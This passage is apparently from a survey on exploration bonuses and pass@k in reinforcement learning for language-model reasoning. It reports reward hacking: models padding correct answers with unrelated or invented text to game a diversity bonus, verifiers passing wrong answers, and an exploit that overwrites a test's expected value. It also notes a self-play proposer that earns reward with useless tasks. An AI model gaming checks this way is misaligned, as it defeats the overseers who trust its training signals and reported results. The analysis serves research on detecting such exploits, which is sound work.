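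What a response is compared with matters as much as how its novelty is measured. Comparing it with the rest of its group needs no storage, but a response that appears once in every group can keep earning the bonus indefinitely. If the comparison is with a record of past responses, the bonus shrinks as a response becomes familiar. A frozen copy of the starting model gives a fixed standard, but responses that were unusual at the start keep earning the bonus after they become routine.

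### Counting final answers

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) use a simple version of the classical count-based bonus:

bonus = 1/√(N + 1)

where N is the number of earlier occurrences. Something new earns 1, something seen 3 times earns 0.5, and something seen 99 times earns 0.1.

A program can count how often each final answer appears, because answers repeat while long texts almost never do. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) base novelty on outcomes in *Outcome-Based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) place that work among methods that weight whole responses by rarity.

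Suppose a model has answered a problem with 15 99 times and with 18 three times, and both answers are wrong. Under the formula above, another 15 earns 0.1, another 18 earns 0.5, and any new answer earns 1. This rewards the model for moving away from its most common wrong answer before it has found the right one. If β is well below 1, a correct answer still scores higher than any new wrong one.

A bonus based on answer counts cannot encourage new ways of reaching the same answer. If a problem has one right answer and only correct responses earn the bonus, they all earn the same amount. This widens the gap between correct and incorrect rewards, but GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows in the same proportion, so the advantages don't change. The bonus therefore affects training on such problems only if wrong answers can earn it too.

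### Measuring directions in hidden states

The bonus that Tuyls and colleagues use can separate two responses with the same answer. For each response, they average the model's last-layer hidden states over all the tokens and compress the result to a list of 512 numbers, the vector h. The bonus is

h′Σ⁻¹h, with Σ = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢ′

The sum runs over every rollout in the group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Σ measures how much of the group lies in each direction, and its inverse gives less weight to directions shared by many rollouts.

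Suppose λ = 1 and four rollouts have vectors of length 1, three pointing the same way and the fourth at right angles to them. Σ has the entries 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2 in these two directions, so the three similar rollouts each get a bonus of 1/4 = 0.25 and the unusual one gets 1/2 = 0.50. The bonus works like one based on counts, but it counts directions, so it can treat two responses as partly alike.

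If all four rollouts fail, only their bonuses differ, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the bonus weight β. However small β is, the unusual rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, as if only the unusual one had passed. The advantages are the same if all four pass, so training pushes down three correct solutions for resembling one another, as strongly as if they had failed and the fourth had passed. *ExTra* (2026) avoids this by adding its novelty reward after the normalisation, which leaves the advantages from the task unchanged.

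Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. They sampled many responses to each problem and chose a few for the verifier to check, each time taking the one with the largest bonus given those already chosen. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this method improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% over random choice on two mathematics benchmarks, a programming benchmark and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Computing the bonus from an average over all tokens was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the last token alone.

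They then added the bonus to GRPO. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts to match the success rate that ordinary GRPO reached with 256. The bonus helped mostly when the model had many attempts. With up to 64 attempts on AIME, a rival method that favours unlikely correct responses did slightly better.

A related bonus scores the group as a whole. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) turn each response into a vector with a separate embedding model and compute the determinant of L + I, where L contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. A response's credit is the logarithm of the determinant with that response included divided by the determinant without it. In the four-rollout example, the full determinant is 8. Removing the unusual rollout lowers it to 4, so that rollout's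 credit is log(8/4) = 0.69. Removing one of the similar rollouts lowers it to 6, so each of those gets log(8/6) = 0.29.

The determinant avoids a weakness of the more obvious measure, the average distance between pairs, which can score a group of responses higher even when it contains fewer distinct ideas. Suppose two responses point one way and two point the opposite way. If distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle, the average over the six pairs is 1.33. Four responses at right angles to one another average only 1, although they contain twice as many distinct ideas. The determinant is higher for the second group, at 16 compared with 5 for the first.

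Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues observed this clustering when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then asked it 100 times. After ordinary GRPO, it chose Tokyo 97 times. With a bonus for average distance, it chose New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. With the determinant as the bonus, it named 11 cities, the most common one 45 times.

### Measuring surprise

A prediction-error bonus treats a response as new if another network fails to predict something about it. *Random network distillation* (RND), which comes from work on video games, uses a small network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on the policy's responses. Its error falls on familiar kinds of response and stays high on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty.

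Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) adapt RND to language models in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. Their small networks read the policy's hidden states, averaged over the response, at three depths of the model. At each depth,

novelty = ‖target output − predicted output‖ / √d

where d is the number of outputs, here 512. The bonus uses the average over the three depths. If the prediction is off by 0.2 on every output, the novelty is 0.2, and with a weight of 0.5 a correct response scores 1.1 instead of 1.

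Adding this bonus to *DAPO*'s training recipe made Qwen3-1.7B's answers more varied but no more accurate. Over 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, compared with 8.5 without the bonus. Each problem has only one right answer, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong. Mean accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 45.6% to 45.1%, and pass@64 fell from 74.6% to 74.4%. The two other models tested had similar small losses.

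Maniparambil and colleagues got a better result with a different kind of surprise, giving a bonus to correct responses to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns low probability. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on hard mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning had reduced the number of tentative hypotheses per solution by 70% and the number of times the model backtracked by 80%. The bonus brought both back towards their earlier levels. On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 problems, pass@32 was 29% with ordinary training and 36% with the bonus.

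That is a difference of seven problems, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. One plausible reason is that they started with different kinds of models. Punjwani and Goldblum's Qwen3 models had already learned from larger models trained with reinforcement learning, while Maniparambil and colleagues began with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning and could observe the useful habits disappearing.

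### Weighting rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues try to measure methods directly. They sample eight rollouts per problem and give all eight to a larger language model, which sorts them by their main idea and ignores differences in notation, algebraic detail and length. If f rollouts share a strategy, the training program multiplies the advantage of each by

1/f^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary GRPO.

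Suppose four of the eight rollouts pass, so each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. Three of the passes use the quadratic formula, one factorises, and no failed rollout uses either method. With α = 1, the factorisation keeps its advantage of +1 and the other three passes get +0.33 each, so the factorisation has as much weight as the other three combined.

The same multiplication applies to failures. If the four failures share one strategy, each gets −0.25, but a failure that is the only one to use its strategy keeps the full −1. A promising new method with an arithmetic slip therefore gets a larger penalty than a common mistake. The weights also have no effect when all rollouts fail or all pass.

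Hu, Wang and colleagues measure performance by averaging pass@k over all k up to a limit. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems with up to 256 attempts, this average was 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary GRPO and 0.335 with the strategy weights. On text-only mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, the weighted model only matched the untrained one, at 0.291. On medical cases the three averages were almost the same (0.682, 0.686 and 0.690). The gains over other exploration methods were also small. For Qwen3-8B on physics problems with up to 64 attempts, the average was 0.365, compared with 0.361 for *DAPO*. The judge also needs a lot of compute, because a 72-billion-parameter model had to read every reasoning trace from the 7-billion-parameter policy.

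### Paying for the best of several attempts

A trainer can avoid measuring novelty by making pass@k the training objective. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, partly because exploration bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. Their method credits each response by how much it is expected to beat the best of K − 1 others.

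With pass-or-fail scores, a correct response's credit is the chance that K − 1 other rollouts, picked at random from its group, all fail. For K = 4 and a group of 16, the credit is 1 if the response is the only success, 0.48 if it is one of four, and 0.009 if it is one of twelve. Problems the model already solves often therefore have little influence on training, which reduces the pressure to concentrate on one dependable solution.

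Takashiro and colleagues also subtract a baseline that makes the advantages in each group sum to zero. This raised average pass@256 over five mathematics benchmarks by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% on a small Llama model, compared with an earlier method without that baseline. A pass@k objective has no separate bonus for the policy to exploit. But two correct solutions in the same group get equal credit even if only one is new, and a group with no correct solution still provides no training signal.

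### How a model games the bonus

A policy can learn to satisfy any measure of novelty in trivial ways. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when they combined their diversity bonus with a check of the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem, mark its answer in the required format, and then write about something unrelated. In one example, it correctly counted a girl's coins and then began a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The answer had already passed the check, and the unrelated text made the response look different from the rest of its group.

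They tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model learned to add text related to the prompt instead. After correctly working out how long a man called Bobby spent on his breaks, it made up a second problem about walking Bobby's dog, which was similar enough to the prompt to pass the check and still added variety.

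The padding stopped when Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model, a network trained to rate the quality of the whole response. With the reward model, the success rate over ten attempts on GSM8K was 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for GRPO, while single-attempt accuracy was about the same (76.3% and 76.8%). However, the reward model's score is learned rather than exact, so it contains errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

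Viteri and colleagues show that a bonus can also fail when the learner maximises it perfectly. They describe a machine with a display and an alarm. The alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the learner must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Play keeps the display on, showing digits and colours that vary at random according to a rule the learner already knows. The learner can hear the alarm in both modes.

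Inspection is the better choice for learning. A learner that inspects knows the rule and can simulate everything the display would have shown, but one that plays can never be sure that an alarm that has stayed silent won't ring later. Yet a count-based bonus totalled over 64 steps or more always leads the learner to play, because the display keeps producing observations it has seen less often. A reward for surprising observations also leads it to play. Both reward variety that carries no information, much as the GSM8K bonus did.

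Rewarding a learner for the information it gains works better. Viteri and colleagues prove that the total expected reduction in uncertainty increases with every real improvement in exploration, provided that only finitely many versions of the world are possible and the learner gives each some chance. But some rewards based on the size of each change in belief are higher for learning three facts one at a time than for learning four at once, because the separate changes add up to more. These results concern ideal learners without a task reward, and computing the expected reduction in uncertainty for a language model's reasoning would be far harder than measuring distances between responses.

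### Capping, fading and gating

In practice, trainers restrict the bonus. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), combines three restrictions. A cap limits how much a response can earn for being different. The weight of the bonus shrinks during training, which favours variety early and accuracy later. Only correct responses earn the bonus, a rule known as a *correctness gate*.

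Two simple measures of novelty compare a response with the others in its group. One is how little its wording overlaps with theirs, on average. The other is the share of its formulas that appear in no other response, so a solution with eight formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.25. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.0 over six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the formula measure and 42.3 with the wording measure, compared with 40.7 for GRPO with the looser upper clip.

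The gate made a large difference. When all responses could earn the bonus, or only wrong ones, the model wrote longer and longer text to collect it, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but that claim can't hold for the reward they use, because when two solutions are equally correct, the more unusual one earns more.

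Punjwani and Goldblum use the same gate for the same reason. It ensures that every correct response outscores every wrong one, whatever the bonus weight. They found training unstable without the gate because the model could raise its reward by producing novel nonsense.

If every rollout fails, as can happen on the hardest problems, none receives the gated bonus and the group again produces no update. The ungated bonus of Tuyls and colleagues does provide a signal in this case, but the unusual failure it rewards may be no closer to a solution. *ExTra* keeps the gate and handles such problems with a separate mechanism that regenerates responses from a prefix.

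Tasks without a single right answer need a different test for which responses can earn a diversity reward. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) has a reward model rate five responses from the frozen starting model. It sets the threshold at the lowest rating plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. With ratings of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and a fraction of one half, the threshold is 3.5. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language and broken formatting. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model, prompted in its various roles, named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the starting model.

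A correctness gate blocks only the responses its verifier rejects. The padded GSM8K responses would have passed one, since their marked answers were right. A verifier that accepts wrong answers causes a worse problem. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the model must replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, giving a 12-digit answer made of 1s and 2s. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so a wrong answer that ends correctly gets the same reward as the right one. The other ten digits can be anything, so 1,024 answers pass and only one of them is right. If a bonus for new answers were added behind that gate, it would reward the 1,023 wrong ones too.

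### Giving the bonus to a separate model

Even with a reliable verifier, a gate protects only the abilities that the verifier tests. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still score highly on mathematics problems. They found that the models trained directly with the RND bonus did modestly worse than the starting models on tests of general knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. They suspect that longer training with such a bonus would cause larger losses.

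They divide the work between two copies of the starting model. The *explorer* trains with the novelty bonus and is never deployed. The *student* never receives the bonus and learns from the explorer only through selected solutions. One round goes as follows.

1. The explorer trains for 200 steps on correctness plus the gated RND bonus.
2. A filter keeps its solutions that have the right final answer, finish within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. For each problem it keeps only the shortest, up to 500 in total.
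3. The student learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student then trains for 100 steps on correctness alone.

Several explorers can run in parallel, and another round can start from the finished student. In later rounds, the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Training takes 300 steps in total, the same as the ordinary *DAPO* run. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

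| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| *DAPO* | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| *DAPO* with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| *DAPO*, four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
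| Explorer and student, full method | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

The bonus slightly harmed a model trained on it directly, but a method that included it beat a training run four times as long. The student also avoided the loss of general abilities.

The gain required both filtering and the final training stage. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.1% with ordinary *DAPO* and 52.8% with the complete single round, which imitates filtered solutions and then trains further. Skipping either the filtering or the further training gave 49.8%. The choice of bonus mattered less. The single-round average over the five benchmarks was 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with a version of the hidden-state bonus, and 47.4% with distance from the nearest past responses. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating short, correct solutions rather than from novelty.

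Too large a bonus can also make the student's answers less varied. At a bonus weight of 2, the explorer averaged 23.6 different answers over 64 attempts at each AIME problem, but its student averaged only 7.9, fewer than the starting model's 8.9. The student's answers were most varied at a weight of 0.75 and most accurate at a weight of about 0.5. The bonus tended to make the explorers' reasoning support their final answers less well, although the effect was mild by the last round.

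Keeping the shortest correct solution is a good defence against the padding that Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues saw, because it favours a plain response over a padded one. The same rule could backfire on a programming task with a flawed test, where rewriting the test may take fewer tokens than solving the problem. The filter would then select the exploit for the student to imitate.

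## Does exploration find solutions the starting model could not reach?

A method that raises pass@k may have made the starting model's rare solutions more common, which researchers call amplification, or it may have produced solutions that the starting model could not reach. Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning goes beyond amplification.

A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write any text. Researchers therefore treat a solution as out of reach if the starting model doesn't produce it within a fixed number of attempts, between 64 and 4,096 in the experiments below.

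### Trained models that fall behind

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) framed the dispute by comparing trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This reversal is now known as pass@k inversion. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 kept falling.

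Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning only amplifies solutions the starting model can already reach. On one AIME competition, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that check covered just two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, beat its starting model at every number of attempts per problem (k).

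Simple ways of adding exploration did not raise the trained model's pass@k to the starting model's level. Increasing the rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, as did raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the policy near its starting point.

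### How solid is the inversion?

Pass@k values at neighbouring k come from the same samples, so one model's curve staying below another's over a long range of k is weaker evidence than it looks. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) therefore counted an inversion only if the trained model was significantly ahead of the starting model at some k and significantly behind it at a larger k, on the same problems. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, with response limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. One model narrowly met the standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests.

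A tight limit on response length hid how much one starting model could solve. A response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, and starting models tend to give long-winded responses. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out in 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained from it. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR never fell behind the starting model at 8,000 tokens, but it seemed to at 16,000 and clearly did at 32,000.

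Yang then used 1,060 fresh competition problems and the 32,000-token limit. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their starting models between 10 and 60 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Four new policies trained with GRPO from another small model fell behind it at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A model trained by imitation stayed ahead throughout. The inversion therefore occurs in small models, but it is less general than the 2025 curves suggested.

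One of the two small models that fell behind was ProRL, which came from an unusually long training run that researchers often cite as evidence of new ability. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues, its developers reported lasting gains on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks and plateaus on others. The same model can gain on those tasks and lose on competition mathematics. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem that, under its assumptions, an inversion occurs if and only if training lowers success across the very hard problems.

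### How a few lost problems outweigh many improved ones

Training can have opposite effects on problems that were equally hard at the start. Yang gives two AIME problems that the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@256 is 92% on both. Training raises one success rate to 7% and lowers the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 3.5%, but average pass@256 falls to 51%, because pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100% on the first problem and drops to about 2.5% on the second.

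Yang found that performance on hard problems improved on average. The loss at large k came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model had solved, where the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Over 99% of its responses to these problems still ended normally with a marked answer, so neither length nor formatting explains the loss. Even when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, the trained model failed to solve most of them.

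Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the starting model solves rarely, roughly 0.2% to 10% of the time. A group of eight rollouts often contains no correct answer to such a problem. GRPO then makes no update from that group, so it doesn't directly reward the wrong answers. But updates from easier problems change the parameters that all problems share, and the rare solution can become less likely before training has sampled it.

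Zhou tested this account with a method that protects such problems. It samples eight responses to each problem from the frozen starting model. If any response is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. If none is, the method replaces the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the starting model on that problem. About 70% of the problems get this protection. The table shows results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The GRPO and protected rows average three runs, and the two rows between them are single runs.

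| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 22.9 | 70.8 |
| GRPO with protected problems | 29.0 | 73.0 |

Across all problems, GRPO only very slightly lowers the share solved within 256 attempts, but Zhou reports a drop of 39 points on the rarely solved problems. The published counts are inconsistent, with more lost problems listed among the rarely solved ones than among all problems, so the 39-point figure is better evidence that the loss is concentrated in rarely solved problems than of how large it is.

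The protected run beat the starting model at 256 attempts, but Zhou does not claim that it found anything new. Amplifying solutions the starting model already reaches can by itself lift the whole pass@k curve above that model's. For example, raising a problem's success rate from 0.2% to 2% increases its pass@256 from 40% to 99%.

### Can training for many attempts add new solutions?

If ordinary training neglects rare solutions, one remedy is to train for pass@k. Takashiro and colleagues did this with an objective that credits the better of two attempts. GRPO remained competitive at very small k, but their method outperformed it at moderate and large k. Their method could have done better by losing fewer of the starting model's solutions or by finding new ones, so this result doesn't show whether it found solutions the starting model could not reach.

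Work by Barakat and colleagues, cited in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, 2026), shows that training for pass@k can also lower pass@1, because an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. Rare solutions may also be of limited use for training. Liu, Qian and Chen trained models to imitate correct answers that the models had found by repeated sampling. Answers found in the first few attempts improved single-attempt accuracy on logic questions, but those found only by deeper search added nothing overall.

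In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case that exploration can find new solutions. They argue that a problem the model solves even once in eight rollouts is practically solved at 256 attempts, so further training on it can only narrow the range of solutions the model produces. In a 20-epoch run, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

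Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success among the eight rollouts. GRPO would learn nothing from such a group because it subtracts the group's average score, which leaves every attempt at zero. But they score a failure −1, and a rule that doesn't subtract the average can use that score to make the failed attempts less likely. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. They also found that some problems with no success in 256 attempts became solvable early in ordinary training, while a larger number of solvable problems became unsolved. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones.

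Some of that turnover must be due to chance, though. A problem that a model solves 0.3% of the time on average has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so a few problems would look newly solved even if the same model were tested twice.

The largest rise came when a teacher model supplied solutions that the policy's own exploration had not. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the policy solves in 256 attempts. The policy imitates these solutions and then trains with GRPO, and the cycle runs three times. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The result fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

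### Agents that can search

An agent receives new information as it works, so it might compose strategies that a model answering from memory cannot. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *pass@(k,T)*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent normally needs one search for the director's name and a second for the nationality. More attempts with only one search each don't make up for the missing second search unless the agent already knows or guesses part of the answer.

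Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, with a search tool that returns one of ten paragraphs. One copy learned by GRPO and the other by imitating expert search records. "Comparison" questions need two independent searches, while in "bridge" questions the second search depends on the first. The table shows how many questions of each kind, out of 100, each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Models had up to five rounds on the search questions.

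| Test questions | Starting model | Imitation | GRPO | Gained / lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 / 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 / 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 / 1 |

On bridge questions, the GRPO model scored slightly worse with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), about the same with four, and four points better with 64. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do.

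The evidence is weak. Five questions were gained and one was lost, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. The imitation model gained five mathematics problems overall without any mathematics training, which suggests that these totals can drift by about that much. The starting model also solved 67 of the bridge questions with one search per attempt, so many of them do not strictly require the two-step chain.

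Zhai and colleagues' explanation is close to amplification. They find that training shifted probability towards existing strategies that more often led to correct answers, without meaningfully enlarging the set of strategies. Neither model benefited much from extra rounds after two searches. On the five newly solved questions, the starting model typically found the right first paragraph but failed to use it to build the second search, whereas the trained model copied the needed name directly. This could count as a new ability or a more reliable old one, depending on how a new ability is defined.

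Another run added a novelty bonus of 0.1 for any attempt that retrieved a set of paragraphs no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. It solved 78 bridge questions, including four that the starting model had missed, but missed three that the starting model had solved. A memory conflict on the shared computers stopped this run at step 700 of 1,000, and the plain run had also solved 78 at step 850 before reaching 81. The comparison therefore does not show whether the bonus helped or hurt. The bonus may have had little to add, because the starting model already used about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts at a question.

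### What pass@k cannot measure

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the probability of a correct response. It does not measure how that probability is divided among different solutions, as Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*.

Suppose two models each solve a geometry problem in 20% of their attempts. One always uses coordinates. The other solves it with coordinates, similar triangles, trigonometry and vectors, each in 5% of its attempts. They have the same pass@k at every k, including a pass@10 of 89%. If the problem changes so that coordinates no longer work but the other methods still do, the first model's success rate drops to zero, while the second still succeeds 15% of the time and has a pass@10 of 80%.

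Rath and colleagues observed something similar in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on school mathematics, either with GRPO or by having it imitate its own shortest correct solutions. Over 32 attempts at each problem, GRPO reduced the number of different answers by 1.3 on average, and imitation increased it by 0.56. Much of that difference arose because the GRPO model was more often right. But its correct solutions were also about 15% less varied in wording, though wording is only a rough sign of how varied the methods were. Despite these differences, the two models had similar scores, with pass@8 at 91.4% for GRPO and 91.0% for imitation, and pass@32 at 96.9% and 97.2%.

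When k is large, a model can also score well by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not explain their result, but these samples are small, and lucky guesses on a few problems can shift the score on a 30-problem benchmark by several points.

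Pass@k seems more reliable on programming tasks because their tests are much harder to pass by guessing. The tests can still have flaws, though, and pass@k counts a program that exploits one as a solution.

### Amplifying whole solutions or combining parts

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether exploration finds new solutions depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu proposes measuring separately whether the model ever samples a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts and whether it can perform each step when given that step alone. If the model samples complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it can perform every step but never samples a complete solution, the difficulty lies in combining the steps. If it can't perform some of the steps, it must learn those first. Qu has so far tried the scheme only on synthetic tasks with three small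 models.

Some evidence suggests that training can teach models to combine skills. Liu and colleagues cite synthetic experiments in which trained models handled combinations they had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by combining two existing ones, then tested them on combinations of three. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4%, up from 40.3% when trained on the original problems alone, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78.4%, up from 58.5%. Training on combinations of two therefore carried over to combinations of three, but these are average accuracies, so the starting models may have solved the longer problems occasionally.

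### What this means for exploits

If training mainly amplifies existing behaviors, the exploits to worry about already occur in the starting model at low rates, and developers can look for them by sampling that model before training. The sample has to be large because training draws so many rollouts. Zhou's runs drew 2,048 per update for 1,000 updates, or about two million. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would appear about 20 times in that many rollouts even if its rate never rose, and each rewarded occurrence makes the next more likely. Checking only 10,000 attempts before training would miss that exploit about 90% of the time.

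If training also combines steps, even a very large check of the starting model can miss an exploit. Suppose an exploit requires three steps: opening the test file, working out which value it compares, and overwriting that value. If the starting model takes each step in 1% of its attempts, independently, it completes the exploit once in a million attempts. But the first two steps are also useful for honest debugging. If training raises the rate of each to 50%, the model completes the exploit once in 400 attempts, before any exploit has earned a reward.

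Qu's second measurement suggests also testing whether the starting model can perform each step separately. A model that can do all three may later combine them, even if it never did so in any sample taken before training.

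## What happens when a model writes its own training tasks?

GRPO learns nothing more from a task once every attempt succeeds, so a fixed set of training tasks becomes less useful as the model improves. In self-play, the model writes new tasks as it learns, in a role called the *proposer*, and attempts them in another, the *solver*. New tasks require behaviour that the old ones did not, so the proposer adds exploration pressure without changing how the solver samples. But training rewards the proposer too, and it can learn to earn that reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing.

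### One round of self-play

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, describe a round in which the tasks are small Python programs.

1. The proposer writes a function and an input for it. The function might sort a list and add the first and last items, with [9, 3, 4] as the input.
2. An executor, which is a program that runs code, runs the function and records the output, here 12.
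3. A validity check, or *gate*, decides whether the task enters the training pool. This one requires the function to run without errors and to give the same output twice.
4. The solver reads the function and the input and predicts the output, in a group of 16 attempts.
5. Each correct prediction earns the solver a reward. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and GRPO updates both roles.

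Pu and colleagues use one model with two prompts. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model separately because they found that the two roles interfered with each other when sharing parameters. Larger systems have since shared parameters successfully, with extra steps to balance the two roles' updates.

### How hard should a task be?

Two systems are the usual starting points for this work, and they reward the proposer differently. Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2025, trains on code tasks like the one above. Its proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but receives nothing if all or none succeed (*CompassPlay*, 2026). R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues released in August 2025, trains on written questions and gives the highest reward when s is one half. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu,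 Belli and colleagues, 2026) writes a reward of this shape as 1 − |2s − 1|.

| Attempts solved, out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the solver completes a task once in eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 under Absolute Zero's rule and 0.25 under R-Zero's. Absolute Zero pushes the proposer towards tasks that the solver can barely do, while R-Zero pushes it towards tasks that the solver completes half the time. At that success rate, a group of attempts contains the most contrast for GRPO to learn from.

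Sampling noise narrows the difference between the two rules. A task that the solver completes 1% of the time usually goes unsolved in eight attempts, so its average reward under Absolute Zero's rule is only 0.07. The average peaks at 0.65, for tasks that the solver completes about 26% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for the other rule's peak.

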